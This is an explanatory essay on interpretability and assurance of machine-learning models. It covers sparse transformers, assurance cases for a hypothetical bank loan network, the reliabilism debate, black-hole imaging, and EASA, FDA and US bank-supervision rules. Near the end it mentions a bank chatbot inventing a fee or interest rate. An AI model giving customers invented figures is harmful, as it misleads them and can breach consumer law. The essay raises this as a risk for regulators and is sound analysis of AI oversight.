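Fewer parameters make some proofs and inspections easier, but a network's design can matter more than its size. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes the opacity of neural networks to dense connections, which let many inputs affect each other at once.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformer language models on Python code without most of these connections, by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

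The researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on 20 simple tasks. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

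Gao and colleagues predicted a failure by inspecting another circuit. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It estimated the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average. When they tried one, the model closed a nested list with a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

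Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

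By July 2026, researchers could explain only a minority of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They tested each rule by setting the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applies.

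Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should make little difference. To count as an explanation, a rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the effect, and restoring the weight elsewhere could recover no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

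| Model | Weights | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori (2026) | Sparse | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori (2026) | Ordinary | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Ordinary | General text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85 per cent or more of the nonzero weights tested in the sparse models had no reliable rule for when they matter. Even a reliable rule does not explain what the model does with the weight. The study covered only one type of layer.

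Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models in 2020. An X-ray model of this kind first scores signs that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. The doctor can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes. The design loses any information that the named concepts do not cover, which is a serious problem for language because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. Adding unnamed features recovers some performance but makes part of the model opaque again.

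### When a narrow model is more brittle

A narrow model will probably fail more often than a broad one when real cases vary in ways its training data do not. Amir Gandomi, a data scientist who favours small curated datasets, acknowledges in *The Big Shrink in LLMs* that models trained on them may generalise less well. The COVID-19 models trained on X-rays from a single region had this problem.

Curation can cause this problem by removing too much. If the bank trained a chatbot only on its own edited help pages, the chatbot would learn little about spelling mistakes, slang or angry customers. A general language model's training data includes plenty of all three. Thrun and colleagues raise the same concern in medicine. Their filter can't distinguish a spoiled sample from an unusual one that comes from a rare form of a disease, so it may remove cases that a model needs in order to recognise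 varied diseases. They want a specialist to review the samples it flags.

A broad model has less of an advantage when the form of the input is fixed. The loan network receives twelve numbers for every applicant, regardless of how the applicant writes. A language model that took the applications as text could draw on more information about unusual occupations, but its estimate might also change with the wording of a job title, so the bank would need to test for that too.

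A small dataset can even make a model less brittle if it is designed to cover the missing cases. Julian Faraway, a statistician quoted in the same article as Gandomi, points out that randomised drug trials allow reliable decisions from few patients, while larger collections of ordinary records can have hidden biases. The bank's experiment of approving a random share of the applicants it would normally refuse would work similarly, since a few thousand of those loans could reveal more about such applicants than another 200,000 loans its officers chose.

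Narrow models also need a way to recognise cases outside their range. Thrun and colleagues tested FlowXAI's labels on 638 samples from a second laboratory that measured a different set of proteins. They had to retrain the system, using 200 samples each time, so the test shows that the method can be used in a new laboratory, but not that an already trained model can. When distinguishing patients from healthy people, the retrained versions correctly classified 99 per cent of the cases they labelled confident and 69 per cent of those they labelled challenging. Even among unusual samples, which the filter had kept out of training, they correctly classified 98 per cent of the cases they labelled confident.

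The bank can compare a narrow and a broad model by leaving one branch or one year out of the training data and testing both models on the omitted records. For a general language model, the bank would have to use records that the developer could not have included in training.

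## Combining the evidence to decide whether a model may be used

The bank now has a test score, a proof of the income clause and a record of use. It can't add them together, because each concerns a different claim. Engineers in safety-critical industries organise such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to submit one, called a "safety case", to the regulator.

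### An assurance case for the loan network

An assurance case divides a top claim into sub-claims that would together establish it. Its author gives evidence for each sub-claim and lists the doubts that could defeat it. Some doubts concern the evidence itself, such as whether a clerk recorded the wrong outcome for some of the test loans. Others concern the step from the evidence to the claim, such as whether the test loans differ from next year's applications. These are easier to overlook because they can remain even when the test loans are recorded accurately.

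Suppose the bank ran its network on 150,000 applications in a trial where loan officers still made every decision, and recorded what the network would have decided. The bank now wants to claim that for the next year the network can decide all personal loan applications without an officer.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network is wrong about no more than 11 per cent of applicants | An error rate of 10 per cent on 20,000 held-out loans | The test loans include nobody whom an officer refused |
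| Between incomes of 20,000 and 100,000, a higher income never raises the estimated risk | A mathematical proof | The bank may have retrained the network since the proof |
| The network approves a loan whose repayments exceed the applicant's income less than once in 50,000 applications | No such approval in the trial | Next year's applicants may differ from those in the trial |

The doubt about refused applicants defeats the first sub-claim, because the top claim covers everyone who applies. The bank could collect the missing evidence by lending to a random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. It could also narrow the top claim to applicants who pass a first screening, in which officers turn away the people they would have refused before. That would make the test score relevant again, but the bank would save much less of its officers' time. If it launches the network without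 resolving the doubt, the assurance case should record who accepted that and why.

The top claim may be false even if all three sub-claims are true. For example, a network that refused everyone over 75 could satisfy all three if the bank had few such applicants. The case therefore also needs an argument that the list of sub-claims is complete. No test can provide that argument, which is a good reason to have someone other than the author review the case.

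A longer list of claims also needs stronger evidence for each one. The score and the trial each support a claim with 95 per cent confidence, so the bank can be at least 90 per cent confident that both claims are right. With ten such claims, that guaranteed minimum would fall to 50 per cent.

Reviewers must be able to follow the case. Ashmore and colleagues want a clear link between the aim of each verification exercise and the guarantee it provides, with the assumptions and limitations stated. When a model breaks a requirement, they want the report to contain enough information for someone to find and fix the cause.

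### When two kinds of evidence clash

Suppose a tester changes only the branch code on some applications and finds that the network halves its risk estimates when the code is changed to that of the branch that used to lend only to doctors. The bank then trains a second network without the branch code. This network does better on the branch test, but its error rate on the held-out loans is 10.3 per cent, up from 10.0 per cent for the first.

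The bank should not average the two results. The score accurately measures the model's performance on past loans, but the branch test gives the bank a reason to doubt that past loans are a good guide to future ones. If the branch now lends to all kinds of people, the bank should accept the slightly worse score. The pneumonia researchers faced the same conflict, because the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death improved their model's score.

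A proof can also seem to conflict with the record of use. Suppose the network refuses an applicant in March with an estimated risk of 0.16. The applicant gets a pay rise, applies again in April and receives an estimate of 0.18, which the proof appears to rule out. An investigator would rerun the March application, changing only the income.

If the estimate rises, the proof may be faulty, or the bank may be running a different version of the network from the one in the proof, in which case the test score may not apply to the running version either. If the estimate doesn't rise, some other input must have changed between March and April. For example, the network may count recent credit applications, and the March application raised the count. The proof would then be correct, but the bank's specification would need a clause about people who reapply.

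### Whether a good record is enough

Nothing in the bank's assurance case explains why the network gives the estimates it does. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a serious gap.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Doctors still had good reason to prescribe it before then because they could see that it worked. London thinks people should likewise judge medical AI by its accuracy and not insist on an explanation.

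Durán and Jongsma defended a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, in 2021. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They do not need to understand how it works, just as a biologist can trust a microscope without knowing much optics.

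Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, asks instead whether people can understand the world better through an opaque model. Sullivan argues that the obstacle is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity itself. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. In the bank's case, there is plenty of evidence that income affects whether people repay. If the bank added applicants' photographs and the score improved, it would have no comparable evidence connecting faces with repayment. A short, readable formula based on faces would have the same weakness.

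Critics of reliabilism reply that a model that has been right "most of the time" has been right in a particular set of cases, and the next case may not belong to that set. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, did much worse at the University of Michigan than the company's own figures suggested. Somebody who knows how a model works can sometimes predict which changes will matter, which can't be done from its record alone. The OpenAI researchers did this when they realised that a very long list would cause their small language model to make mistakes.

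The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, whereas most evidence about medical models shows only how well they predict. Companies also update their models, while a drug such as aspirin stays the same.

Reliabilists can answer that understanding may not carry over either. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before a fatal collapse. The reasoning was sensible, but a large trial published in 1989 found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

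Both sides are partly right, and they disagree most about unfamiliar conditions. When the economy is stable, several years of good results are better evidence for the loan network than a plausible account of how it works. But the bank has no record of how the network performs in a recession, so even a partial understanding of what the network relies on would help the bank decide what to test before one starts.

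### Black hole images

Doboszewski and Elder side with the reliabilists but try to state what a record must contain before anyone should trust it. Their example is the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one Earth-sized telescope. The telescopes capture only a small part of the incoming signal, so many different images fit the data and a program has to fill in the gaps.

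The analysis is slow. The collaboration published its famous first image of a black hole in 2019 from observations made in 2017, and its results from the 2021 observations did not appear until 2025. Planned telescopes will produce far more data, which makes faster machine-learned methods attractive. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting them:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
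2. The developers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers have tested the method in an area that they have already explored by other means.
4. The method's results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for more observations of a familiar kind. Going beyond what astronomers have already explored also requires the fourth.

A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope photographs shows how the conditions apply in a familiar domain. Researchers trained an opaque classifier on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had found. The classifier then flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Doboszewski and Elder consider the classifier reliable despite its opacity. But scientists confirmed only about two thirds of its finds, so the classifier and experts together deserve more trust than the classifier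 alone.

One study used simulated galaxies to train a model to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. The model was accurate to about 10 per cent on galaxies from the simulation program it was trained on, but it failed on galaxies from a second program. A model trained on the second program's galaxies likewise failed on the first's. Tests using only one program would have missed this problem.

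PRIMO, a machine-learned method for making black hole images, is a harder case. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot gas around black holes. It learned which fine details usually accompany which coarse shapes, and used them to produce an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a neural network, and its calculations are fairly easy to follow. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations it was trained on than about those calculations.

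The simulations match the observations of M87's black hole reasonably well, but not those of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. The collaboration compared many simulations with eleven observed properties of Sagittarius A*, and each failed to match at least one. Six had seemed to match all eleven until the researchers ran them for longer. Nobody knows which assumption is wrong, or whether one of the measurements is wrong instead. An imaging method trained on these simulations could inherit the error, even if its own calculations were transparent.

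PRIMO has passed some useful tests. For example, after training on simulations with one rate of spin, it could reconstruct simulated black holes that spin at other rates. But it uses the same observations as the 2019 image and relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from that image, so agreement between the two images is weaker support for PRIMO than it seems. Doboszewski and Elder would not trust details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because they can't be checked independently. They would accept opaque methods for monitoring black holes that astronomers have already imaged.

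The bank should be equally careful about which evidence it counts as independent. Suppose it trains an additive model on the same 180,000 loans, and both this model and the network rate a certain refused applicant as a good risk. This is weak evidence that the applicant would repay, because both models were trained only on people whom officers had approved. Data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders would be a much better check.

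The four conditions mostly allow opaque models to speed up work that other methods can already do. They are less helpful when an opaque model outperforms every alternative, as DeepMind's hurricane model does at predicting storm tracks. In that case, disagreement with weaker methods is little reason to reject the model, and forecasters can compare its predictions with the tracks that storms actually take.

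Doboszewski and Elder also point out that a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. They see good reasons to prefer interpretable models for sentencing and probation, where fairness matters and the defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision. A good track record doesn't provide those reasons. Even if the bank's network were right about 99 per cent of applicants, a refused applicant would still want to know why.

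### Approval in aviation

Regulators must decide what evidence to accept while this debate continues. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers break the requirements down into smaller ones until they can connect each to a piece of code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that this method may not fully describe a learned model's behaviour.

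EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends the scrutiny to the training data and process. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and explain how they selected and labelled the data. They must also provide evidence that the model performs well on new cases and stays stable when its inputs change slightly. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks could supply part of this evidence. EASA also expects monitoring after approval, and asks for more evidence when people rely more heavily on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output.

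EASA does not require a model to be interpretable. Its guidance lists learning assurance and explainability separately in the contents, and the agency says that the level of explanation should suit the situation. A pilot who has seconds to respond to an alert needs different information from an investigator after an accident.

These requirements are not yet binding. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for systems that assist people or work with them, and a second will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. The framework covers supervised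 learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they do not. EASA still lists large language models among the emerging technologies it is discussing with industry.

### Changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on changes that manufacturers make to a model after approval. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for a model that developers want to retrain every few months.

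Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

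Suppose a company sells a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the program each year and releasing the new version only if it finds at least 90 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a fresh set of images. It could also require the new version to do no worse than the old one on patients who do not yet have a chest drain, to guard against the known shortcut of recognising the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

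The plans rely on tests agreed in advance. The FDA does not require the model to be interpretable, but it does want users to receive information about how the device performs and what has changed.

The guidance has no separate rules for language models. Such plans suit them less well, because a company can specify how it will retrain an X-ray classifier but may not know how a supplier's next language model will differ. In November 2024 an FDA advisory committee discussed medical devices based on generative AI, and in November 2025 it discussed those for mental health.

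According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the European Union's AI Act applies its full rules for high-risk systems directly to medical devices, but relies mainly on aviation law for civil aviation. The rules for AI safety components in such products take effect on 2 August 2028, after a delay agreed in 2026.

### Supervision of bank models

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance will mostly concern banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

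The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge" by reviewers, so that developers do not simply approve their own models. Reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. They do not have to belong to a separate department, because the supervisors care more about the quality of the review than about how the bank is organised. This gives banks flexibility but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a reviewer was independent.

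Validators should examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it. They can judge the design of some models by the underlying theory, but for others the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models are more practical. A bank can therefore use an opaque model if it has other good evidence.

Many validators would ask why a bank needs an opaque model. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes practice under the 2011 guidance and recommends comparing a model with both simpler and more complex ones. If an interpretable model performs about as well, Sudjianto and Zhang would choose it. This is close to Rudin's proposal, except that no rule requires banks to do this.

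The April guidance applies to the loan network but not to the bank's chatbot, because it excludes generative AI. It also excludes agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The title uses US federal agencies' current term for AI in general. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements.

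The framework bases the level of scrutiny on what could happen if a system fails, not on how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced language model that only drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

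The OCC also includes explainability in the risk assessment. Examiners consider whether someone can trace an output to reasons that satisfy the bank's legal duties, such as the duty to tell applicants why it refused them. The model need not be readable, but an opaque one is harder to defend in lending. If the bank takes its stated reasons from a post hoc explanation, it needs evidence that they match what the model did.

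Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, for language models, the OCC expects examiners to look at several kinds of testing, including deliberate attacks and using another language model as a judge. Human oversight counts for little if reviewers approve outputs too quickly to check them or lack the authority to stop the system. A chatbot that invents a fee or an interest rate could put the bank in breach of consumer law, even if it gets nearly every other answer right.

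Validating a system once may also not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a system's behaviour can change when someone edits its prompt or a supplier updates the model. The assurance case for the bank's chatbot should therefore name the exact model and prompt the bank tested, and the contract should require the supplier to announce changes before making them.
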